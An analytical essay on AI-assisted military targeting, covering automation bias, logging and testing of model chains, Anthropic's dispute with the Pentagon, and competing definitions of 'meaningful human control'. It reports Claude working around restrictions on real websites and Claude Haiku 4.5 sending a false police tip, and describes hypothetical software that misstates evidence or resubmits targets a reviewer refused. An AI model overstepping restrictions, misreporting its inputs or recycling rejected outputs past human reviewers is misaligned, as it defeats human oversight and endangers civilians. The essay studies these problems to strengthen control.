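The case for planning software is that it may make fewer errors than people. In 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas called DASH 3, in which six companies and an Air Force team tested planning tools with American, Canadian and British operators. The tools proposed courses of action for a simulated battle, such as routes for a bomber and the aircraft needed to support it. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the results. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best machine solutions reached 97 per cent.

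Reducing the error rate can matter more than having a good reviewer. If 3 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches none of them, 30 errors get through, compared with 50 if 10 per cent are wrong and the reviewer catches half. An army that insisted on slow human planning to keep people involved could therefore end up with more bad plans.

But the comparison favours the software, because the 97 per cent figure is for the best machine solutions and the 48 per cent figure is for people in general. Henley does not give the number of plans or say who judged them. People added the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions". In the previous round of tests, the software had only matched human accuracy. Breaking Defense contrasts DASH 3 with other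 recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

"Viable" also means that a plan could work, given the facts in the simulation. A plan to strike a school could be viable in this sense if it had a good route, enough fuel and the right missile. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support for using software to plan routes and timetables than for letting it decide what a building is.

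Better software may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The total number of errors could still go down, but a reviewer who has approved 300 good recommendations in a row may be badly prepared to catch a bad one.

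### What training and design can change

The cadets' results suggest that education helps. West Point teaches all its students about AI, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of it. They were also less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training caused the difference. Cadets choose a military career, more of them study science or engineering, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against the public's 52 per cent, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers allowed for this.

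An AI system can be designed to make people think before they accept its answer. Holbrook and colleagues point to work by Buçinca and others, who reduced over-trust in AI during a task about planning healthy meals. Their methods include making people wait and deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, and showing it only on request. A targeting system could similarly withhold the database's label for a building until the reviewer has described the building from the image.

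Having reviewers make a judgement before they see the system's recommendation would not be enough by itself. Participants in Holbrook's experiments chose an answer before the robot gave its own, and they still changed it in most cases where the robot disagreed. Most approval screens offer even less protection because they show the recommendation first. An early judgement is much more useful if the reviewer can then look for new evidence to settle the disagreement.

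In the Israeli study, more detailed explanations made people as willing to accept the software's information as a human officer's. That helps if the recommendation is right, but if the detail comes from the same faulty database, it may make a wrong target more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

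The procedure for refusing needs to be designed as carefully as the procedure for approving. War on the Rocks argues that command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat exercising judgement as a duty or as "friction to be minimized". If refusing takes a written justification and a call to a superior while approving takes one click, an officer with doubts has a reason to approve anyway.

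In a machine-to-machine loop, a refusal can also become the next prompt. The software may rewrite the nomination, as the convoy planner changed its route, and send it back. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all wrong targets, and the system resubmits each refused target once to a second, equally good reviewer who doesn't know about the refusal. A wrong target gets through unless both people catch it, so its chance of approval rises from 50 per cent to 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. To prevent this, the system could keep the refusal and its reasons attached to the target, and return the target for review only when somebody has new evidence.

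## Who can see, test and stop the system

A refusal stays attached to a target only if the software keeps records. Reviewers depend on records, but investigators, testers, model developers and members of Congress depend on them even more, because they usually get involved after the decision.

### What an inquiry would need

According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the US military was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI. If that answer is accurate and the officials who gave it had access to the right files, the records of those strikes don't show which software was used, let alone what one program wrote to another.

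It is unclear whether Maven keeps the prompts that its functions generate, or for how long. Storing them would take little space. If each of 340 targets a day required 200 prompts of 50 kilobytes, the text would come to 3.4 gigabytes a day.

A useful log has to cover every step, including those that no person watched. In this hypothetical example, a chain of programs proposes a building near a port:

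| Time | Program and version | Input | Output | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:02:10 | Target database, copy of 1 March | Request for military sites near the port | "Building 12, barracks", last checked in 2015 | None |
| 06:02:14 | Image model 4.1 | Satellite image of 20 February | "Building", confidence 0.91 | None |
| 06:02:19 | Language model, March release, with prompt template 7 | "Describe Building 12 in one sentence", plus both results above | "Building 12 is a barracks, confirmed by imagery" | None |
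| 06:02:21 | Ranking program 2.3 | The sentence | Fourth of 60 targets | None |
| 06:09:40 | Approval screen, layout 5 | The sentence, the coordinates and the rank | Approved after 12 seconds | Duty officer, by name |

The language model's prompt included the date of the last check, but the model left it out of its answer. The model also wrote that imagery had confirmed the barracks, when the image model had recognised only a building. Investigators who had only the database entry and the approval would probably blame an old record and a hasty officer. If they also had the 06:02:19 entry, they could find the fault in template 7 and look up every other target that had been processed with it.

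Investigators may also want to rerun the step, for example to find out whether the model would have kept the date if the template had required it. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one rerun proves little. If a model drops the date in 5 per cent of runs, 20 reruns have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of showing the fault at least once. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 reruns.

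To rerun what a system did, investigators need the same model and data. The department wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so the old ones may soon be unavailable. In March 2026 its chief information officer ordered staff to remove all of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Unless someone archived the version of Claude that was running on 28 February, investigators can no longer rerun what it did on the first day of the war with Iran.

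Somebody also has to read the records in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one of the company's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But according to Fortune, the incident took two months to detect and report, even though Anthropic had built the model and could study its behaviour closely. A delay that long would have outlasted the 38-day campaign against Iran.

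### Testing after a change

The Pentagon and cloud companies check the security of each new version of Claude. They then give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits against the Pentagon.

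A new model triggers this procedure, but it is unclear what testing follows when another part of the chain changes. For example, someone might shorten template 7 and delete the line about the date of the last check, or a data supplier might start sending positions in a different format. Either change could put a wrong target on the screen even if every model in the chain had passed its tests.

Testing whole chains is much more work than testing models. If a chain has five functions and users can choose among four models for each, it has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible versions. Testing each model alone takes four evaluations, and testing each function with each model takes 20. Those 20 would catch many faults, but not those that appear only when one model summarises another's answer.

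The chain also includes people, and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that model tests rarely measure whether operators rely too much on the output. It adds that these tests reveal little about behaviour under time pressure and in a military hierarchy. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel show that researchers can measure over-reliance, at least in a simulation. The department could run similar trials on its own screens, planting wrong targets among correct ones.

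Careful testing could fit within the 30-day deadline. To be 95 per cent confident that a chain makes a particular error in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 realistic cases without that error. At half an hour of expert judgement per case, that is 1,500 hours, or seven people working eight hours a day for 30 days. But they would have to repeat this work for the next version and for each of the other suppliers.

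The department has been reducing the staff who might do such work. In May 2025 Hegseth told the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major weapons independently of the services that buy them, to cut its staff by about half, to 46. His memorandum called some of the office's functions redundant. In January 2026 the AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless a statute imposes them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on 1 May the department raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

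A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance, the requirement that AI be reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum neither made an office responsible for assurance nor directed money to it. They do not oppose speed and think much of the removal of old barriers was long overdue, but they object that the department removed the old system before building a new one.

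Common Dreams, a news site critical of Hegseth, writes that he has also overseen the dismantling of efforts to reduce civilian harm, and quotes his contempt for "stupid rules of engagement". Central Command reportedly had only one specialist in this work left. Such specialists do not test software, but unlike a model evaluation, they can ask whether a building in the database is still correctly labeled.

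The department is hurrying mainly because an adversary might adopt AI faster, and it accepts imperfect alignment as the smaller risk in its strategy. Safety can also be a reason to move fast. After the Minab strike, engineers added a warning about inconsistent intelligence to Maven. If every change had required six months of tests, officers would have used the old version for the rest of the campaign. But someone still has to check even a fast repair, in this case to make sure the new warning appears when it should.

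### What Claude's maker could see

Anthropic could not watch how the military used Claude Gov, the version of its model that it supplied. The department or a contractor ran it, and Anthropic could not read the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was running. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but the tool could not intervene and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Most of this comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. He had an interest in the outcome, but the government offered no evidence against his account and relied on his description of the testing.

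A maker's training before delivery can still influence what a model refuses to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Staff noticed, and Anthropic, Claude's maker, worked with its partners to fix the problem. When models prompt one another, a refusal would go to another program. A format check might catch it, or the next model might treat it as a finding about the target.

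The contract with the department's suppliers also banned certain uses, but the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. If a program had broken the rules, or had fed Claude ten-year-old database entries, the company would have known only if somebody reported it. The engineers knew most about the model's weaknesses but could not see the mistakes it made in use. Officers who might have seen those mistakes could not retrain the model.

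### The dispute over two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

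Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should have no veto over operations. A company that knows how its model fails has good reason to rule out some uses, and an elected government is also right not to let a company choose its military policy.

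On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force the company to supply Claude without restrictions on the grounds that the model was essential to national security. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Claude was still in Maven when American strikes on Iran began the following morning.

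The label comes from laws against sabotage. One of them defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. In a memorandum, Emil Michael argued that Anthropic met this definition because the terms it insisted on would give it a veto over military operations. He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He complained that it had sought a role in approving operations and had questioned a use of its technology that its contract permitted.

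Much of the government's case weakened in court. The approval role turned out to be an offer Anthropic made at a December 2025 meeting to grant exceptions to the two bans if officials called for permission in real time. Having to call would have worked poorly in a battle, but the offer would have loosened the bans. An unnamed executive had asked a contractor about one operation, and Amodei had then told the department that he had no objection to it. The government stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

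Anthropic answered that the department could simply stop buying from it. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Congress had designed the law to guard against hostile saboteurs, and that Hegseth was using it to punish an American company for its public statements and negotiating position.

Two federal courts have reached opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures |
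| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend a second label, based on a different law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Two judges to one uphold the second label |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond, and could state no basis for expecting sabotage. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, not at contract terms that a company demands openly. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

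The appeals court considered a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

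On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

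Rao's reasonable worry about a black box applies to every supplier. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind. If the department's tests could not detect a maker's deliberate change to a new version, they might also miss an accidental one, in Claude or in any model that replaced it. The argument for excluding Anthropic therefore also counts against putting other companies' models into service within 30 days.

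The two bans would have done little about machine-to-machine loops. A chain in which Claude prompts other programs, nominates a building as a target and waits for an officer to press a button is decision support, so it probably would not have counted as lethal autonomous warfare. Even if Anthropic had won the argument, the intermediate steps would have been just as hard to inspect.

### The terms for OpenAI and Google

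On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. The order covers OpenAI and Google, whose models now run in Maven, as well as Anthropic. At the February meeting he told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and the principle of human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department already reflected both in law and policy. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the department's business, told his staff in a message that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal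 capacities.

In practice, the terms differ in who can change them. Anthropic's two bans would have stayed in place whatever the law allowed, until the company agreed to change them. A term that permits any lawful use changes when the law does, and a principle based on the department's own policy changes when the department rewrites that policy. The current directive, for instance, allows autonomous weapons that pass the department's reviews. None of these terms has much effect unless somebody can check how the model is used, and only the department and its contractors could check how Claude was used.

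### How long it took to remove a model

The removal of Claude is the best public evidence of how quickly the Pentagon can take a model out of its systems. Hegseth announced the decision on 27 February. The chief information officer's order of 5 March set a 180-day limit, which ran out on 1 September. Maven had switched by then, but in mid-September about a tenth of classified work had still not moved.

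Staff could surely have disconnected Claude within a day if they had been willing to lose its functions. But in the middle of a war, the department preferred to keep using a model it had called an unacceptable risk while it waited for replacements to be ready. Commanders who discovered a dangerous fault in a model would face the same choice. They are more likely to switch it off if people have practised doing the work without it, or if a tested older version is ready to replace it.

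It is unclear who can halt a single run, though the model's maker cannot. An officer can reject the final recommendation, but public accounts of Maven don't describe a control that stops the programs that produced it. Such a control would also have to cancel prompts already waiting in other programs. Otherwise, some of those programs would keep working from the rejected result.

### What Congress and the public learn

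On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The commission is a bipartisan forum and cannot act on legislation. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or a company that supplies it. The witnesses could warn that human approval might not be enough, as Oliverio reported, but they could not describe what an officer using Maven sees before approving a target.

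Anthropic's lawsuit has made more technical details public. Without it, outsiders would not know that the maker of a model in Maven could not read the prompts or see the risk scores. This is an unreliable way to inform the public, because it depended on a supplier falling out with its customer.

Much remains secret, including Maven's budget, parts of the AI strategy and, as of mid-October, the report on the Minab strike. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of projects such as Agent Network and has said nothing about their status, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew what a vision model fails to recognise could hide from it. That reason does not justify secrecy about how long the department keeps its logs or how many people test its models.

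Even when the law requires officials to inform Congress, they may tell it little. Before Hegseth could use the first label against Anthropic, he had to tell several congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why he had rejected them. Lin found that he sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The government conceded procedural errors.

In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed that lawmakers question Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and protections for civilians. Members with security clearances could start in a closed session by asking for the complete record of one target, from the first database entry to the approval. If the department could not produce it, the members would know that an inquiry into a mistaken strike could not reconstruct the decision.

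## What "meaningful human control" means

A complete record of one target would show what each person did, but not whether any of them was really in control. People most often judge that by the standard of "meaningful human control". They disagree about what it requires, so whether a chain of programs meets the standard can depend on which definition is used.

### A pledge that promised too little

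In 2011 a doctrine note from the British Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire without asking anyone would be "only a small technical step" and would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control".

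The two statements are compatible, because somebody always sets the limits of a mission, even for a weapon that then picks its own targets. The British campaign group Article 36 pointed this out a month later, in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), and concluded that "human control" alone was too weak a promise. It asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

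- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon. They also know "why any specific object has been suggested as a target".
- **Action.** A human operator does something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Article 36's deeper objection was to the idea that software could solve the legal problem. No formula fixes the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement. In its view, the law also gets its force from people who could break it but choose not to, a choice that a machine merely applying a rule does not make.

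### Why a vague phrase spread

In May 2014, states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Many welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, called the idea "intuitively appealing" although nobody had defined it precisely. Diplomats could discuss the idea without knowing much about the technology or predicting how the technology would develop.

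The vagueness also let opposing sides use the same words. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every decision to attack, while others thought a reliable, well-designed system could be under control without anyone approving each target. Many speakers also dropped the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. UNIDIR asked whether control was equally necessary at every stage, from collecting intelligence to deciding on the strike, a question that matters far more for a chain of programs than for a single weapon.

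UNIDIR thought a precise definition might not be necessary, since the law of war doesn't define "unnecessary suffering" either. But states have argued over unnecessary suffering since the nineteenth century and have banned particular weapons because of it, so lawyers can compare a new weapon with past cases, while meaningful human control has no such history. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a clear definition it could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only seems to settle a problem.

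The phrase has since spread well beyond weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes its use in many other contexts, and writers on self-driving cars and medical software have adopted it. Its origin has become unclear. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit it to two philosophers at a Dutch university in their introduction, but to Article 36 a few pages later. They also report that it still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. The United States rejects the term in favour of "appropriate human judgment".

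### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre wrote their paper eight years before Horowitz's Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons. They began with how people already use weapons. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, had proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If most ordinary weapons fail the committee's test, it is of little use for identifying what autonomy changes.

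Still, some arrangements clearly fall short. They describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target. By contrast, a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but understands the weapon and the situation well enough to judge whether to shoot. From such cases they derived three components:

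1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the operators have had proper training, so that people can control it effectively.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot may bomb a target that others chose, and each person then answers for their own part. The paper adds that relying on others "does not mean blind trust", but the others it refers to are human. If a program chose the target, the pilot is relying on a decision that perhaps nobody answers for.

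They also left open a dispute over whether meaningful human control is only a way of making sure that armies obey existing law, or is itself a new rule. Under a new rule, a weapon could be illegal even if an army could use it in full compliance with existing law.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) compares Horowitz and Scharre's definition with three others, including a later one from Article 36. The other three all require that somebody can intervene. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to adopt the standard for AI in targeting, thinks Horowitz and Scharre were right to leave this requirement out, because armies already use weapons that would not meet it.

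Basing the standard on current practice has a drawback, however, because practice can drift. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, finds that their use has created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role in targeting is acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre treat supervised air defences as examples of meaningful control, partly because at least 30 countries have them and the systems have raised few legal questions. Yet they also cite the 2003 Patriot accidents as a real example of machine error for which possibly no human was accountable. Long use without much protest is therefore weak evidence that people are in control.

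### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory from the philosophy of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help but be unable to leave the house, because his way of deciding doesn't respond to that reason.

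The philosophers treat the software, the weapon and the operators together as one way of deciding. They call its responsiveness *tracking*. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are at a target. The system tracks that fact if two statements are true:

- If children were there, the system would report them.
- If no children were there, it would not report any.

The system must also follow the relevant people's moral reasons. If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to change the plan, the system's behaviour has to change too.

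Both statements are about what *would* happen, so one correct answer proves little. In the paper's example, a tennis fan sees Roger Federer about to beat Rafael Nadal on television and concludes that Federer is this year's Wimbledon champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer then wins the real match too, so the fan is right, but would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. An old entry in a target database can be correct by accident in the same way. In another example, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which worked well until someone gave it a picture of a husky in the snow.

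*Tracing* requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The responsibility can come from a decision made well before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

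Tracing is demanding because it requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody then satisfies the condition, even though everybody has behaved more or less reasonably.

The account is permissive in other respects. Read literally, it might allow one engineer who understood a system and accepted responsibility for it to satisfy tracing for years without ever seeing a target. A system can also track bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they consider control necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. They don't specify how reliable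 tracking must be, and they concede that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant.

Scholars disagree about whether someone must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Peter Asaro says someone must. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they send the weapon out. The philosophers agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that today's procedures are enough, because requiring commanders to understand complicated software doesn't ensure that they do.

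### Control spread across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who spoke with more than 50 targeting practitioners, thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong person. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Her main example is in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that gives her views, not the organisation's.

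An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. The pilot flies within bombing range of the compound, and a computer suggests the best moment to release the bombs. The pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bombs down. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence or carries out a legal analysis.

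The pilot's role is uncomfortably close to that of the person with the light bulb. But intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander examined the target beforehand. Ekelhof therefore describes control as distributed across many people, "and sometimes technologies", at different phases of targeting. She would ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over its critical decisions. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* takes the same approach to an imaginary strike that kills six noncombatants, asking about the weapon's designers and the campaign planner as well as the weapon's operator.

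This fits the six steps from request to order much better than a test of the last person does. The risk is that everyone assumes somebody else has checked, as with the database entry for the school in Minab. The F-16 pilot's trust is reasonable because people examined the compound. If programs replaced those people, the pilot would receive the same package with the same headings. Ekelhof's account shows investigators where to look for control, but she doesn't say how much an organisation needs.

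### Attempts to make the idea usable

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, a group of 13 researchers that includes van den Hoven, therefore turned tracking and tracing into four properties for designers:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate. A targeting program might be allowed to assess isolated depots, for instance, but not buildings in a town.
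- The people and the AI have suitable and compatible representations of the situation and of each other. An officer who believes that the software checks the age of a photograph, when it doesn't, has a wrong representation.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

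In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues focus on the individual overseer. They had civilian rules in mind, above all the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, but their conditions apply easily to an officer at a screen. They say the overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The other definitions mostly leave out self-control and intentions. An exhausted officer may lack self-control, and one who mainly wants to clear the queue before the shift ends has the wrong intentions.

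*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, by a research group at NATO's Science and Technology Organization, takes the widest view. NATO released the report, dated December 2025, on 14 January 2026. It distinguishes control in real time from control exercised beforehand, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. According to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group found 17 possible ways to secure control and concluded that it needs attention throughout a system's life. The methods range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and organisational training, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

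The group's "holistic bowtie model" links human-machine systems to organisations, societies and larger systems such as Earth and space. That breadth is useful to an army planning a ten-year programme, but much less so to an investigator trying to determine whether anyone controlled a particular strike, because a list of methods sets no threshold for sufficient control.

### Three programs and one minute

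In a hypothetical case, a vision model analyses drone video of a warehouse and labels some long crates as rockets, with 70 per cent confidence. A language model receives the label and the building's database entry, and writes "Warehouse in use as a rocket store", leaving out the confidence figure. A ranking program then puts the warehouse second on a list, proposes a bomb and estimates that no civilians will die.

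The officer on duty sees the sentence, one still image, the coordinates, the proposed bomb and the casualty estimate. She has a minute to approve or reject the target, and nothing can fire unless she approves. She has been trained on the screen and knows that she will answer for the decision, but nobody has told her that the language model drops confidence figures. She approves the target. The engineers know about the missing figures but assume that officers watch the video. They have tested each program but never the whole chain. The chain keeps a full log.

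The US Army tried a similar chain of three systems in 2020. TITAN combined data from various sources, Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. DiNapoli reports that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover these systems because none of them is a weapon system.

| Definition | The case passes | The case fails | Missing information |
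|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Action: she starts the attack | Information: she sees a conclusion, not why the software reached it | Who answers for the database and the software |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Her decision is conscious | Testing and training | Whether a person verified the target earlier, so that she can judge lawfulness |
| Tracking | A rejection stops the attack | The sentence would be the same at 55 or 99 per cent confidence | How often the chain reports rockets that aren't there |
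| Tracing | None shown | The engineers know the limits and she feels responsible, but neither does both | Whether a commander or planner does both |
| Ekelhof | Cannot tell from the final minute | Cannot tell from the final minute | Who developed the target, checked it and estimated the harm |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Explicit links: the log connects the programs to an officer aware of her responsibility | Compatible representations; responsibility that matches ability | Whether anyone defined where the chain may be used |
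| Sterz and colleagues | Power: she can reject | Knowledge | Whether she was tired, and whether she was trying to catch errors or clear the list |
| NATO STO | Not a pass-or-fail test: one person has real-time control of the approval | Not a pass-or-fail test | What control people exercised beforehand, and with which of the 17 methods |

The officer most clearly passes the tests of her power to say yes or no. Most of the tests she fails concern what she knows, and she would fail the same tests whatever was in the crates. If they do contain rockets, she is like the tennis fan, because her belief is correct but the software would probably have given it to her even if they didn't.

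Testers could supply the figure that is missing for tracking. Suppose the chain reports rockets in 95 per cent of the warehouses that contain them and in 10 per cent of those that contain only pipes. If one warehouse in ten contains rockets, then out of 1,000 warehouses the chain correctly nominates 95 of the 100 that contain rockets and wrongly nominates 90 of the other 900. Nearly half of the 185 nominations are wrong. Any threshold for "reliable enough" therefore has to account for how rare real targets are, and the philosophers' definition leaves others to set that threshold.

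Small changes to the case affect the definitions differently. More time with the same screen would not reveal the missing 70 per cent confidence figure. Adding that figure would fix the tracking failure in the table and partly meet Article 36's requirement for information, but it would not show whether the warehouse has another use.

Now suppose that an analyst who knows the programs' weaknesses compares the video with a recent photograph from another source before the language model writes its sentence. The analyst signs the result and accepts responsibility for it. This satisfies the tracing condition. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the officer can rely on the analyst's judgement, much as the F-16 pilot relies on other people's, although the army would still have to test the whole chain and train the officer properly. The comparison would also count as a real human check for Ekelhof.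 The officer still has only a minute, so under most of these definitions an army would gain more from putting a well-informed person in the middle of the chain than from giving the officer more time at the end.

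## What control requires when AI advises and people decide

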